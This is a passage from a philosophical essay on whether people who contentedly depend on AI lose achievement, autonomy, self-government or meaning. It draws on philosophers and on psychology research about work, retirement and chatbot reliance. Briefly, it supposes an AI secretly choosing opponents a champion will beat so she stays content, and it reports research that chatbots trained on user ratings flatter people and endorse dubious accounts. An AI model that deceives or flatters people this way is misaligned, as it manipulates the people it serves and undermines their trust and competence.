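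Wall describes a harder case, in which a person has exactly the life she wants, and would have been given a different one if she had wanted it, but never controls which life she gets. Suppose an AI knows a woman so well that it books the holidays she would have booked, rents the flat she would have picked and arranges for her to meet the man she would have chosen to marry. She is delighted with all of it. Anyone who thinks her life still lacks something thinks that living on one's own terms takes more than satisfaction. But the AI could easily fix this by asking her, and people can depend on AI contentedly without it making such choices for them.

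Autonomy suffers more when people lose a way of life they have committed themselves to. Wall gives the example of a family farmer driven out of business by the market. Likewise, the surgeon whose work AI took over when she was 45 lost a life she had chosen, but her granddaughter never chose that life.

### Is the satisfaction all that counts?

A hedonist can accept these accounts of achievement and autonomy and still say that both matter only for the satisfaction they bring. His best evidence is an example that Bradford raises against herself. Washing clothes on a washboard is hard work, but nobody seems to have any reason to do it. She answers that we have more valuable achievements to pursue, and points out that people do bake their own bread when they could easily get better bread elsewhere. But people in contented dependence have plenty of time and few pressing tasks, so if difficulty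 is good in itself, they have a reason to use a washboard, even if they would hate it. The hedonist has a simpler explanation, which is that people bake because they like baking, and anyone who doesn't like it loses nothing by buying bread.

The hedonist's reply faces a difficulty because people take pride in achievements they think are worthwhile. Suppose a mathematician is proud of proving a theorem after six years' work because she thinks it was worth doing. On Hurka's view, her pride is a further good, because it is good to love a good thing for what makes it good. On the hedonist's view, the pride benefits her, but the proof, apart from its usefulness, was not worth being proud of. The hedonist can accept this, since a pleasure can be good for someone even if it rests on a mistake. But he still has to show that she is mistaken, and so far he has shown only that achievement without satisfaction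 looks unattractive. Moore's objection to Sidgwick applies here too, because achievement might still add something to a life that contains satisfaction.

### Could the attachment be out of date?

To show that people are mistaken, a welfarist can explain why they would care about achievement and autonomy even if neither had value of its own. For most of history, people who avoided difficult tasks went hungry, and people who let others run their lives were at the mercy of landowners, husbands or kings with interests of their own. Parents who wanted their children to do well taught them to persevere and to stand up for themselves. We would then admire effort and independence for their own sake out of habit, much as Sidgwick supposed. People readily gave up washboards, which supports this explanation because it suggests that most of us will let a machine do a difficult task if it serves the same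 purpose.

The explanation that we value achievement because it was useful applies equally well to pleasure. Animals that enjoyed eating and hated being burnt left more descendants, so usefulness also explains why we value pleasure and dislike pain. If that kind of history discredits the value of achievement, it should discredit the value of pleasure too, and hedonism would fail.

A hedonist can answer that his judgement about pain doesn't rely on an inherited taste, because anyone with a toothache can tell directly that it is bad. This may be the best argument for hedonism. But a person who has finally understood a proof, or left a domineering husband, may feel she can tell just as directly that this is good, and not only that it feels good. The history of our taste for achievement and autonomy is a reason to be less sure of her judgement, but it doesn't show that she is wrong.

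### Games and invented purposes

A more conciliatory welfarist can accept that achievement and autonomy are good in themselves, and point out that people who depend on AI could have them in other forms, such as games. Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer's goal, getting a ball into a hole, can be described without mentioning golf. The rules forbid easier ways of doing it, such as carrying the ball there, and she accepts them because they make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine is not playing a game, since he would rather have the machine.

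Suits thought that people in a utopia, with everything provided, would spend their lives mainly on games. One of his utopians builds houses by carpentry when he could order them telepathically, because carpentry takes more skill. Hurka doesn't agree that games are the highest good, but he thinks that good ones have value because they are difficult and people play them for their difficulty. According to *Games and the Good Life*, Tasioulas instead holds that play itself is good and gives achievement in games its value. Nguyen, as Hurka describes him, emphasises the beauty that players can find in their own activity. On all these views, games can have value even if nobody needs the result.

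Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a more extreme future, which he calls "post-instrumental", where human effort serves no practical purpose. One of his suggestions is artificial purpose, which Hammerton (2024), in a review of the book, describes as AI designing engaging tasks that make full use of people's abilities. Purposes can also come from other people. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of the same work, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so the climber makes a real difference by reaching the top. The reviewer finds this gimmicky and suggests that playing for a team one's community cares about is a more natural version.

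Chess is a good test of these ideas because machines have been better at it than people for decades. Suppose a girl takes it up at eight, trains for four hours a day and becomes national champion at 24, though a phone could have beaten her at any point. Her title still took years of difficult and competent work, so it counts as an achievement on Bradford's theory, just as climbing a mountain does even if a helicopter could reach the top. On Hurka's model, she scores the same as she would have before computers.

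Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, felt differently about Go. When he retired in 2019, he said that even if he became number one, he would not be at the top. Machines had taken away his chance to be the best there is, and they may also take away the chance to discover something about the game that nobody knew. The young champion may want neither, and she has lost nothing if she wants to play well and beat the other people in the room.

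A medical researcher has lost much more. Hurka points out that people in Suits's utopia could play at medicine, following the same complicated procedures as doctors today, but if pushing a button cures the disease, they never cure anyone. He concludes that such a utopia would lack an important good, but not that it would be worse than our world. As Moore observed, the best possible world could not contain compassion for real pain either, and nobody should wish for more pain for that reason. Nor should anyone keep malaria going to give researchers worthwhile work. Still, if an AI ends malaria, nobody has the achievement that some people would have had if humans had ended it themselves.

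### When every obstacle needs permission

Games among people who depend on AI also differ from ours because their obstacles exist only if the AI allows them. In the future that Bostrom imagines, machines could edit new skills into someone's brain, so even the chess player's early ignorance would last only as long as the AI chose not to remove it. A climber would be in danger only if the AI had agreed not to rescue her. The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten likes Bostrom's passing idea of zones where utopia doesn't apply, but asks what should happen when someone who has fallen into a crevasse there shouts that she has changed her mind.

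Permission alone doesn't make a climb easier. We still admire climbers today, though many could have taken a helicopter. It would be different if the AI interfered with the result, and it would have a reason to, because its job is to keep people contented and a champion who loses her title is miserable. If it secretly picked opponents she would beat, her victories would no longer be evidence of her competence, and neither Bradford nor Hurka should give her full credit for them. So this reply works only if the AI lets people fail, including at things they have spent half their lives on. The welfarist can therefore keep achievement in contented dependence only by giving up some of the contentment.

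Permission may matter more for autonomy. Burra explains that, for Raz, coercion always invades a person's autonomy, even when a natural obstacle that left her with the same choices would not. Wall thinks the difference is very small when a stranger interferes, but large when the interference comes from someone closely bound up with one's life, such as a spouse or an employer. An AI that provides everything is more like a parent than a stranger. But it isn't threatening anyone, and letting a person climb a dangerous mountain is hardly coercion. The climber is more like a child climbing trees in a garden while her parents watch. The climb is real, but she has no say in the limits set for her.

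### Can happiness make up for the loss?

A welfarist can also accept that people have lost some achievement and autonomy but argue that their gain in happiness outweighs the loss. Suppose that on an invented scale the average person today scores 5 for happiness and 2 for achievement and autonomy together. In contented dependence, without poverty and most illness, she scores 8 for happiness. Games, family and private choices still give her 1 for achievement and autonomy, so her total rises from 7 to 9. Bostrom is optimistic for a similar reason. Lives in his utopia could contain experiences so intense and beautiful that they might make up for whatever else was missing.

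Hammerton objects that Bostrom gives no account of how to weigh such different goods against one another, which we would need to know whether the exchange is worth it. Perhaps no such account exists. Wall assumes, following Nozick, that some goods have no single correct ranking. If he is right, adding 8 and 1 may be meaningless, but that would be an equal problem for a critic who said that the loss outweighed the gain. We can often make rough comparisons anyway. Someone who does not know how to compare a symphony with a friendship can still be sure that ending child mortality is worth a good deal of lost achievement.

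This reply is probably the most persuasive of the four, especially when combined with the previous one, which reduces the size of the loss. But it doesn't show that nothing has been lost. Someone who sells her house for more than it was worth has made a good bargain, but she no longer has the house. The reply also compares dependence only with life today, not with a future in which people had the same medicine and kept their share of the difficult and useful work.

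### Who moves the fence?

Everyone who lives under the limits on people's choices should have a say in setting them. So far the argument has concerned individual autonomy, a person's control over her own life. Humanity also has some collective control over its course, and could use it to decide, for example, whether to settle other planets or how much to let AI change human nature. People who contentedly depend on AI could keep most of their individual autonomy without having any of this collective control. Many people today are in a similar position. A nurse in a country of 100 million can choose her job, her husband and her friends, but her one vote gives her practically no influence over her country's direction, let alone humanity's.

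This makes it hard to explain the value of collective control as part of each person's autonomy. If 8 billion people shared control of the world equally, each would have one eight-billionth of it. Suppose complete control over humanity's course would be worth 100 points to a person on the scale above, and that a smaller share is worth proportionately less. If everyone lost their share, the combined loss would be 100 points, which slightly better food would make up for. Wall is sceptical for a different reason. He says most people's dealings with government are impersonal, and that even wrongful legal restrictions can sensibly be regarded as no more significant for one's autonomy than natural obstacles.

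A critic can deny that the value depends on how much influence each person has. Two countries could have the same laws, though one is a democracy and the other is ruled by a wise and kind king. No single citizen has noticeable influence in either, but in the democracy nobody is permanently above her. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that Raz's account is deeply relational, perhaps more than readers have appreciated. In that spirit, a welfarist could add having no master to the list of things that are good for a person. She would then have to explain what is bad about a master who never mistreats anyone. According to Burra, Raz thought an ideal liberal state committed to protecting autonomy could coerce people without insulting them. An AI with the same commitment might be able to do so too.

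The founding generation could also have voted for dependence. Wall distinguishes between living autonomously and having autonomously chosen one's way of life. In his example from Mill, a woman who freely enters a marriage that leaves her no further say chooses autonomously but doesn't live autonomously afterwards. Humanity would be in her position after such a vote, except that most of the people bound by it would not yet have been born. Every generation inherits arrangements it didn't choose, but until now people have been able to change them.

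Achievement gives a welfarist another way to value collective control. People who take part in something as large as ending a disease or founding a republic share in the achievement, and Hurka's model gives extra weight to goals that extend widely through time and over many things. In contented dependence, people can't share in any such achievement. This is a loss to anyone who would have taken part, but not to people who would only have watched. Griffin says that even if our twenty-fifth-century successors flourish as we want them to, this will not make our own lives better, because it falls under no heading on the list. The same must be true if our wish that they govern themselves is fulfilled.

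So a welfarist can count the end of self-government as a loss, but only to the extent that it makes particular people worse off, which may be quite small. Critics who still consider the loss enormous have to deny step 1, unless humanity as a whole can have a well-being of its own.

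## Do people stay contented when they no longer need to act?

A welfarist who thinks that losing self-government would harm each person very little is also assuming that people would go on enjoying their lives without it. This is true by stipulation in the case of contented dependence, but psychologists can study whether it would be true of real people. If people who didn't need to do anything became bored or depressed, their contentment wouldn't last, and a hedonist would have as much reason as anyone to avoid that future. If they stayed cheerful for generations, Mill and the objective list theorists could still say that cheerfulness isn't enough. We can therefore use the evidence to judge whether the case could arise, but not whether its people would have everything that is good for them.

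Nobody has lived in a society where people no longer need to act, so all the evidence is indirect. It comes from research on what people need to feel well, and from studies of people who live without work, depend on a provider or rely heavily on machines.

### Three needs

Self-determination theory gives a strong reason to doubt that the contentment would last. In *Self-Determination Theory and the Facilitation of Intrinsic Motivation, Social Development, and Well-Being*, the psychologists Ryan and Deci (2000) proposed that people have innate needs for competence, relatedness and autonomy. People feel competent when they are effective at what they try to do, related when they have close ties to others, and autonomous when they act willingly, without pressure. Ryan and Deci compare these needs to nutrients. On their theory people need all three to thrive, so friendship cannot make up for a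 lack of competence.

Competence looks the hardest to achieve in a world where machines do everything better. Ryan and Deci say that people stop trying, or just go through the motions, when they don't value an activity, don't feel able to do it, or don't expect it to achieve what they want. Suppose a girl born into contented dependence considers studying medicine. The AI will cure the sick whether she studies or not, so she has at least one reason not to study. She might still do it because the subject fascinates her, but according to Ryan and Deci, such interest also depends on a suitable challenge and a feeling of getting better.

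Wealth probably wouldn't make up for a lack of competence. In studies that Ryan and Deci describe, people who achieved goals such as wealth or fame gained little well-being, while people who achieved closer relationships or personal growth gained more.

Depending on AI need not reduce autonomy as Ryan and Deci define it. They mean a feeling of willingness that "can accompany any act, whether dependent or independent", whereas Raz means being part author of one's whole life. A woman who gladly lets her husband manage the money is autonomous in Ryan and Deci's sense, and a woman who manages it only because he insists is not. They cite research in which nursing home residents had higher well-being if they had more support for their autonomy and relationships. So under their theory, people who depend on AI can be contented as long as they accept its help willingly and have something they are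 good at.

### Do people need what they don't value?

Many psychologists reject the idea of universal needs. They think societies teach people what to need, and that people benefit mainly from satisfying the needs they value. Some argue that autonomy helps only people in individualistic societies, such as middle-class Americans. If these psychologists are right, a population that had stopped caring about competence would do perfectly well without it, just as, on a desire theory, the voter in the earlier example does better once she stops wanting a say.

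Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*. Their co-authors included Ryan and Deci, who developed the theory. In the first of two studies, 324 high-school students in China and 359 first-year university students in Belgium rated statements such as "I feel I can successfully complete difficult tasks", and rated how important each feeling was to them. The researchers measured well-being by high self-esteem and few symptoms of depression.

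Students who felt more autonomous and more competent had higher well-being. Among students who were otherwise alike, those who scored one standard deviation higher on autonomy averaged 0.36 standard deviations higher on well-being. The corresponding difference was 0.41 for competence and only 0.04 for relatedness, which could easily be chance. The results did not differ detectably between the two countries, or between students who thought the needs more or less important.

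The second study covered 1,051 university students in the United States, China, Belgium and Peru, and measured well-being by life satisfaction and vitality. It also asked whether students' needs were frustrated, for example whether they felt coerced, excluded or like failures. This time all three needs predicted well-being when satisfied and depressive symptoms when frustrated, after Chen and colleagues allowed for how satisfied the students were with their health and finances. Again the pattern held in every country, and it did not depend on how much students wanted each need to be better satisfied.

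These results are good evidence that feeling capable and feeling well go together in quite different cultures, but weaker evidence about people who don't care whether they are capable. On average, Belgian students rated the importance of autonomy at 4.5 out of 5 and Chinese students rated it at 4.4, so the first study probably included hardly anyone indifferent to it. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the Chinese students' answers to the autonomy questions were rather inconsistent with one another, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

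Both studies are also correlational, so a cheerful student may feel more capable because she is cheerful. Ryan and Deci answer part of this objection with diary studies, in which the same person reported better moods and more energy on days when she felt more competent and autonomous than usual. Some people being more cheerful and confident by temperament can't explain this pattern, but a good mood could still make someone feel more capable that day.

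### Life without paid work

The theory predicts trouble for people who have nothing to be good at. Many people already live without a job, and *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews what psychologists, sociologists and economists have learned about them. The reviewers, who work at Google DeepMind, chose studies by their own judgement and favoured those that followed the same people over time or could separate cause from effect.

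Unemployed people fare worst. Losing a job lowers people's satisfaction with their lives by more than the lost income can explain, and the damage grows the longer they are out of work. Yet their day-to-day moods may hardly change. One explanation is that many people don't enjoy working, and losing a job gives them more time for things they like. Suppose a woman has eight hours of work and eight hours of leisure a day, and rates her enjoyment of work at 4 and of leisure at 7, for an average of 5.5. If she loses her job and rates all sixteen hours at 5.5, her average stays the same, although she enjoys each hour of leisure less than she used to.

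A hedonist would say that after someone loses her job, her days are as good as before, even if she rates her life as a whole much lower. But he would also have to count her health. In a Danish study of plant closures, workers who lost their jobs had 79% higher mortality in that year, and still 11% higher two decades later. Denmark has a generous welfare state, so poverty is unlikely to explain all of this.

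The social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that a job gives people more than wages. It structures their time, brings them into contact with others, gives them status, keeps them active and involves them in a shared purpose. David Fryer thought that the main harm of unemployment came from lost income, which leaves people unable to plan their lives. When Creed and Macintyre compared the two explanations among unemployed Australians, financial strain was the best predictor of low well-being, but status, time structure and shared purpose also mattered. An AI that provided for everyone would remove the financial strain but not the other losses that come with having no job.

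Retired people also lack jobs, and most are doing well. In large American surveys, over 90% say they are satisfied with their lives. When Mo Wang followed people into retirement, about 70% changed very little in well-being, about 25% became less happy and then recovered, and about 5% improved, often because they had left a stressful job. He found no group whose well-being fell permanently, though his samples included only people who lived for at least eight years after retiring.

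The main difference seems to be whether people chose to retire. Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel they had to stop working because of illness, a lost job or a relative who needed care. They have worse physical and mental health than those who stopped willingly, even after researchers adjust for earlier health, income and type of job. Some of the gap may arise because people who are miserable in retirement are more likely to say they never chose it. Still, the pattern fits self-determination theory, according to which willingness matters more than whether one works.

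Satisfied retirees still lose abilities. Rohwedder and Willis compared countries whose pension rules encourage people to retire at different ages, and found that early retirement significantly reduced cognitive ability. Comparing countries helps because individuals may retire because their memory is already failing, but governments don't set pension ages for that reason. Other researchers found the same effect in the United States and Britain. So people can become less capable while over 90% of them call their lives satisfying, and a high satisfaction score doesn't show that a population has kept its abilities.

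Retirees can replace some of what work gave them. Volunteering for one or two hours a week is enough to bring measurable benefits, which are greater for people who feel appreciated. Hobbies also help, especially physical ones. Occasionally looking after grandchildren is good for people's mental health, but raising them full-time tends to be stressful. This is encouraging for contented dependence, since people who depended on AI could still have hobbies and look after their grandchildren. Volunteering would be harder to keep up, because AI could staff every food bank and hospital.

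Lottery winners are the clearest case of people who could stop working but don't. In American and Swedish studies, 85% to 89% of winners kept working. Prizes averaged just under $400,000 in the Swedish study and $7.2 million in one of the American ones, where those who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. Winners mostly used the money to take unpaid leave or cut their hours.

The lottery winners' decision to keep working suggests that people value their jobs for more than the pay, but it doesn't show that the winners would have been unhappy if they had quit. Status quo bias would also keep them in their jobs, as would having friends who worked during the day. Winners were more likely to stay if their work was rewarding or central to their identity. In contented dependence on AI, these people could keep doing the same tasks, but nobody would need them to.

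### Living on someone else's provision

Unlike retirees and lottery winners, who have their own money, people in contented dependence would have a provider, as many citizens of the Gulf states and many spouses do.

In 2001, most Gulf governments employed over 60% of the national workforce, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. The jobs were secure and undemanding, and they paid better than private ones. Across Arab countries, public employees say they are happier and more satisfied with life than private employees. Many young Gulf citizens preferred to stay unemployed until a government post came up. A rich state paid for its employees' easy lives, and they seem to have enjoyed them, which gives some support to step 3. But they had jobs to go to, with colleagues and titles, and part of their satisfaction must have come from earning more than their neighbours.

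After the oil price fell in the 2010s, Gulf governments cut subsidies on necessities and often repressed people who objected. The AI in contented dependence never cuts anything, so these cases are a reason not to expect such an AI, but they don't count against the life it would provide.

Research on marriage again suggests that whether people work matters less than whether they want to. In one study, mothers' well-being depended mainly on whether their situation matched their wishes. Mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job did worst, even compared with those who had to work but wanted to be at home. Men who depend entirely on their wives' income are more distressed than men who earn about the same as their wives, but this may have more to do with expectations of husbands than with dependence itself.

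Dependent spouses also find it harder to leave. Women with their own income are more likely to end an unhappy marriage, but no more likely to end a happy one. If a couple divorces after 50, the woman's standard of living falls by 45% on average and the man's by 21%, largely because women have more often given up paid work to raise children. A woman loses nothing by being unable to leave a marriage that stays happy. Contented dependence is like a marriage that is certain to stay happy, but real spouses have no such certainty. Chan and colleagues conclude that societies should protect people's long-term ability to act for themselves.

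### Relying on chatbots

None of these people gave up their abilities to a machine, but some young adults feel that they are starting to. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used AI chatbots at least once a week. Of the respondents, 74 agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. Those 74 typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others.

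In their written answers, dependent users described asking a chatbot before thinking about a problem themselves, and relying on it for schoolwork, decisions and calming down when upset. Many felt their skills were fading. One programmer had started reviewing code instead of writing it, and noticed they were getting worse at writing it. Others doubted they had ever been as able as they thought. "I almost feel helpless sometimes without an AI chatbot," one wrote, but added that they knew they could learn new things without it.

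The same users found chatbots more exciting than the others did and were more confident that society would benefit from them. So people can like chatbots and still be displeased with themselves, which counts against the expectation that an AI will make people content simply by being helpful.

Milton and colleagues interpret these answers with self-determination theory and argue that dependence threatens all three needs. They did not measure the needs, though, and their respondents' reports can't show whether any skills declined. The self-doubt also makes sense for people of that age, who have exams to pass and employers to impress, and some worried about their careers. In contented dependence there would be no employers, and someone who couldn't write code might mind it no more than most people now mind being unable to shoe a horse.

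### Could an AI meet these needs?

Chen and colleagues measured how well the three needs were met by asking students how they felt. Someone in the experience machine could give the highest rating to every statement about competence, autonomy and friendship without ever having done anything or having any friends. So their results support the claim that people need to feel competent, but can't show that they also need to be competent. The feeling is enough for contentment to last, provided that the AI can sustain it.

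An AI could make someone feel competent by teaching her the cello until she plays well or, much more quickly, by praising her bad playing. Developers currently train chatbots partly on people's ratings of individual answers, and Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this teaches the systems to please people in the moment. In studies they cite, chatbots endorsed people's dubious accounts of events far more often than other people did, and flattering chatbots made people more dependent and less inclined to help others. Users also readily took a chatbot's personal advice but were no better off for it. Anderson and colleagues add that people get used to pleasant things, so repeated small boosts may add up to very little.

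They want companies to offer a mode that aims at people's long-term well-being, in which the user chooses whether the AI does a task for her, works on it with her or coaches her. As a coach, the AI might refuse to write her essay and ask her what she thinks instead. An AI could really meet the need for competence this way, since people don't become good at something when someone else does it for them.

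The trouble is that Anderson and colleagues also want the user to be able to overrule the coach. One of the dependent users in Milton's survey turned to chatbots too quickly despite knowing it would probably be better to do the work unaided. Millions of people might do the same every day and never get round to the cello. An AI that insisted they do the work themselves would protect their competence, but people resent pressure, and it frustrates their need for autonomy.

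Good teachers often have to get students to care about dull work. Ryan and Deci describe an experiment in which people came to accept a dull task as their own when the researchers gave them a good reason for it and respected their feelings and choices. A teacher today can tell a bored student that she will need algebra to become an engineer. If people depended contentedly on AI, the best reason an honest AI could give her is that she will be glad to be good at it. That may be enough for music, sport and cooking, which many people already learn for no other reason, but it is harder to imagine it getting someone through ten years of surgical training.

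### When nobody else works either

Almost everyone in these studies lived among people who went to work, and much of the misery of unemployment seems to come from that. In a German study, unemployed people became significantly more satisfied with life when they reached retirement age, though their income and routines barely changed and the only real difference was that they could now call themselves retired. A study of several European countries found that depression fell by 23% when people passed early retirement age, again without a significant rise in social activities or government payments. In Britain, unemployment harmed people's well-being less if their partner, other adults in the household or many people of the same sex in their region were also out of work.

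If nobody worked, nobody would be ashamed of not working. So we should expect people in contented dependence to be a good deal happier than unemployed people are now. The transition might be worse than the final state, because some people would lose their jobs while their neighbours kept theirs. However, extra deaths after a plant closure are more common where local unemployment is high, even though there should be less shame in being unemployed there. Scarce jobs may explain those deaths, and scarcity of jobs would not matter to people whom an AI provided for.

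We can't assume that everyone would be as happy as retirees, either. Retirees often see their leisure as a reward for decades of work and have working children who are glad of a babysitter, and many have only twenty years or so to fill. Someone born into contented dependence would have perhaps eighty years to fill and no contribution to look back on. Chan and colleagues say their review's greatest limitation is that it covers modern, largely post-industrial societies, which have their own norms about work. They suggest studying people who retire very young, and poorer societies where large numbers have long been without jobs.

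The finding that choice matters is the hardest to extend to a humanity that depends on AI. Retirees do well if they stopped working willingly, but not if they felt they had to stop. The first generation might vote to depend on AI, but their grandchildren would have no other option, since nobody could go back to work that people no longer knew how to do. On Ryan and Deci's theory, that need not make the grandchildren unhappy. People can willingly accept a life they were born into, as most accept their native language, and someone who has never wanted a different life doesn't feel trapped. But the girl who wants to be a surgeon would feel trapped, and so would anyone else who wanted other people to need them.

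## Can a happy life lack meaning, and is that a loss?

Someone who wants other people to need her wants more than to feel happy. She may want her life to have a point, which philosophers discuss as meaning in life, or what makes a person's life matter. Thaddeus Metz's *The Meaning of Life* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007, revised 2026) reports that most philosophers agree that meaning comes in degrees and has final value, so it is good for its own sake. Most also agree that it differs from both happiness and moral goodness, since someone can add meaning to her life by becoming an excellent dancer without becoming a better person. Very few philosophers think that life in the experience machine would be meaningful, however happy it was.

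In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman (2026) writes that about once a week since ChatGPT appeared, he has had a fit of dread at the thought that everyone may one day lose their job. People who were content to depend on AI wouldn't miss their wages, so if there is still something to dread, lost meaning is an obvious candidate.

### The contented Sisyphus

In Greek myth, the gods punished Sisyphus by making him push a stone up a hill forever, and each time it rolled back down. Taylor (1967), in *The Meaning of Life*, took this as a perfect picture of a meaningless existence because nothing comes of the effort. Rolling a pebble up the hill would be easier but just as pointless. If he pushed up many stones and they stayed at the top and became part of a beautiful and lasting temple, the same work would have a point.

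Taylor then imagines that the gods take pity on Sisyphus and put a substance in his veins that makes him long to roll stones. His task is the same, but he now wants to do it, and he can do it for ever. At first Taylor says that this existence is as meaningless as before. Later he decides that it is better than the life of the temple-builder, who would finish his work and then have nothing to do for eternity but look at it. Real temples, homes and nations don't last, so if meaning required a lasting result, hardly anyone's life would have any. Taylor concludes that meaning comes from a person's own will to do what he is doing.

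When the gods kindly make Sisyphus want to roll stones, they act much like an AI that takes away a voter's wish for a say and gives her a love of blue ceilings. On Taylor's view, her life could still be meaningful, provided she was doing something she was keen on. Taylor imagines giving migrating birds a cage with plenty of food and protection, so that they never need to migrate again. He calls this "their condemnation", because what counts for them is the flying, not what they gain by it. People who still longed to do difficult things for one another, while an AI did those things for them, would be in the birds' position. But Taylor gives no reason why the AI should not change what they long for, as the gods did with Sisyphus. Taylor's later *The Meaning of Life (III)* takes the stricter view that only creative lives are meaningful, which would rule out the eager Sisyphus and anyone else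 who makes nothing.

### Loving something that deserves it

Susan Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, disagrees with Taylor about the eager Sisyphus. She argues that meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can do something about it. She describes a man who lives to copy out *War and Peace* by hand, and a woman whose world revolves around her goldfish. Both feel fulfilled, but Wolf doubts that their lives are as good as lives can be, because what they love isn't worth that much love.

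Wolf also argues that finding an activity fulfilling involves seeing it as worthwhile. Lying on a beach, for example, can be deeply pleasurable without being fulfilling. So if Sisyphus finds stone-rolling fulfilling, the substance must either have deluded him into seeing some worth in it or dulled his mind until he can no longer imagine anything better. Either way, he is worse off in one respect than when he hated the task, though Wolf allows that people may disagree about whether he is worse off overall.

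Doing something worthwhile without loving it is not enough for a meaningful life either. If Sisyphus's stone happened to scare off vultures that would have attacked a nearby village, and he didn't care, the benefit to the village would add no meaning to his life.

Wolf argues that we should want meaning because people can look at their lives from outside and want to be able to think well of what they see. They also want not to be alone, and someone whose project has independent worth at least shares some values with others who could appreciate it. Merely feeling that these wishes are met doesn't satisfy them, just as a lonely person doesn't gain company by imagining it.

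A hedonist can question how many people have this wish, and Wolf calls it pervasive rather than universal. But even if she is right, people who contentedly depend on AI could have a good deal of meaning in their lives. Her examples of acting from love include visiting her brother in hospital, helping a friend get a sofa downstairs, and staying up all night to sew her daughter a butterfly costume. An AI could carry the sofa and would sew better wings, but the brother would still want his sister to visit, and the daughter may well prefer the wings her mother made. Wolf also mentions gardening and playing the cello, which have never depended on anyone needing them. People can love all of these things without being deluded about them.

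Contented people who depended on AI would lose the kind of life that Wolf gives as a paradigm of meaning, such as Gandhi's or Einstein's. She also suggests that an activity's usefulness makes it a better candidate for having worth, and AI would have taken over most useful activities. Her picture of a Sisyphus whose mind has been dulled is more worrying, because it resembles what researchers mean by enfeeblement. If people lost the ability to understand anything difficult, they might find their pastimes fulfilling only because they could no longer compare them with anything else.

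### Is it enough to appreciate the good?

Metz's own theory demands more of a person than Wolf's. On his view, life gains meaning when someone exercises her rational nature in exceptional ways, for example by making a scientific discovery, creating great art or helping others on a large scale. She need not enjoy these activities, though enjoying them or identifying with them would add meaning. If Mother Teresa had found her charity work boring, her life would still have been somewhat meaningful.

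According to Hammerton, Bostrom concedes in *Deep Utopia* that people in his utopia would lack one crucial ingredient of meaning on Metz's theory, an orientation towards the good that actually produces value. In Suits's utopia, for example, people who play at medicine while a button cures the disease may love humanity, but they save nobody.

A life of contented dependence has more meaning than life in Bostrom's utopia, because people who depend on AI still produce value for one another. Even an AI that can cure a man's pneumonia can't be his oldest friend. People could no longer produce value on the scale that Metz's examples suggest, but few people do that now.

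Bostrom replies that people can be oriented towards the good by being virtuous and by loving and appreciating the good things around them. His utopians would have better opportunities for this than we do, so he asks why it shouldn't be enough for a meaningful life. Wolf would say that passively recognising something's value is not enough, and that a person must create, protect, promote, honour or otherwise actively affirm it. Someone who listens closely to the AI's string quartets and teaches her son to follow them arguably meets this condition by honouring the music, though someone who leaves it on in the background does not. Metz adds that some philosophers no longer think meaning requires a person to do anything, and count being loved, or even resting, as a possible source of it.

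Bostrom calls his own theory "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". On this theory, a person's life has meaning if she has a purpose that takes in most of her life, and strong reason to embrace it that comes from beyond her everyday existence. A monk who gives his life to prayer is the easiest example, since an AI can't pray in his place. But the monk must actually have such a reason, not just think he has one, and if there is no God, perhaps he doesn't. So whether people who rely on AI could have this kind of meaning depends on whether such purposes exist, however well the AI looks after them.

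Hammerton complains that Bostrom shows at least one plausible theory on which utopians could have very meaningful lives, but does not systematically defend it against its rivals. Hammerton also criticises the lack of any account of how to weigh different goods. If happiness rises by 3 points and meaning falls by 1, for example, people gain overall only if a point of meaning is worth less than 3 points of happiness. Bostrom's optimism depends on such a trade being a gain. The economist Robin Hanson objects on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that Bostrom asks what would satisfy people much like himself, when people in such a distant future would probably have quite different values.

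### Living under a kindly superior

Philosophers of religion have long argued about a similar arrangement. Metz describes an "anti-theist" position, which holds that God's existence would make our lives less meaningful. Its supporters say that a superior being who made us for its own ends would treat us like children or servants, which is at odds with the independence of adults. They add that we could keep nothing private from a being that knows everything. One reply is that God would also make greater kinds of meaning available, so people would gain overall.

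An AI that provided for everyone would raise some of the same complaints. It would have to know a great deal about people to look after them so well, and they could not dismiss it. But it need not have made people for any purpose, so it would be less of a master than the God of this argument. It would also offer less in compensation, since it could give people health and free time to find their own meaning, but presumably not eternal life with their creator.

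### Work that a machine could do better

In *Meaning in Life in AI Ethics*, Nyholm and Rüther (2023) argued that AI ethics should consider meaning as well as more familiar concerns, and reviewed what they called a small but growing literature. In *Existentialists wanted*, Waelen (2026) still finds that few philosophers of AI advise ordinary users on how to live.

In an interview with Big Think, Nyholm said that many of his students can't be bothered with demanding texts when they can get an AI summary in seconds, and that this makes both their studies and his teaching feel less meaningful. He still reads the difficult texts himself, but part of the point of teaching them depended on students making the effort too. If most people were content to depend on AI, the few who kept up medicine or physics might have the same trouble.

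*All Play and No Work?* (*Journal of Ethics*, 2025) argues that even if humans carried on working, the mere existence of AI systems would undermine the meaning and value of what they did. It rejects the suggestion that people should retreat to a utopia of games, and concludes that we have a prima facie reason to slow AI development. The claim is plausible for a doctor whose patients would be safer with a machine, because the point of treating them is to make them well. It is much less plausible for a mother sewing butterfly wings or for a chess champion. So it applies mainly to work that people value for its results.

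A common answer is that people can find the goods of work elsewhere, often in better activities. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, replies that activities become meaningful to people through their histories, so some losses can't be repaired even if people have many other sources of meaning. The surgeon who lost her work to AI can take up the cello, but it can't replace the twenty years in which her life centred on operating. Her granddaughter has no such history, and the cello could be as meaningful to her as surgery was to her grandmother. Scripter's argument is a good reason to expect a loss for those who live through the change, but it doesn't extend to people born after it.

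### Are happy people the ones who find life meaningful?

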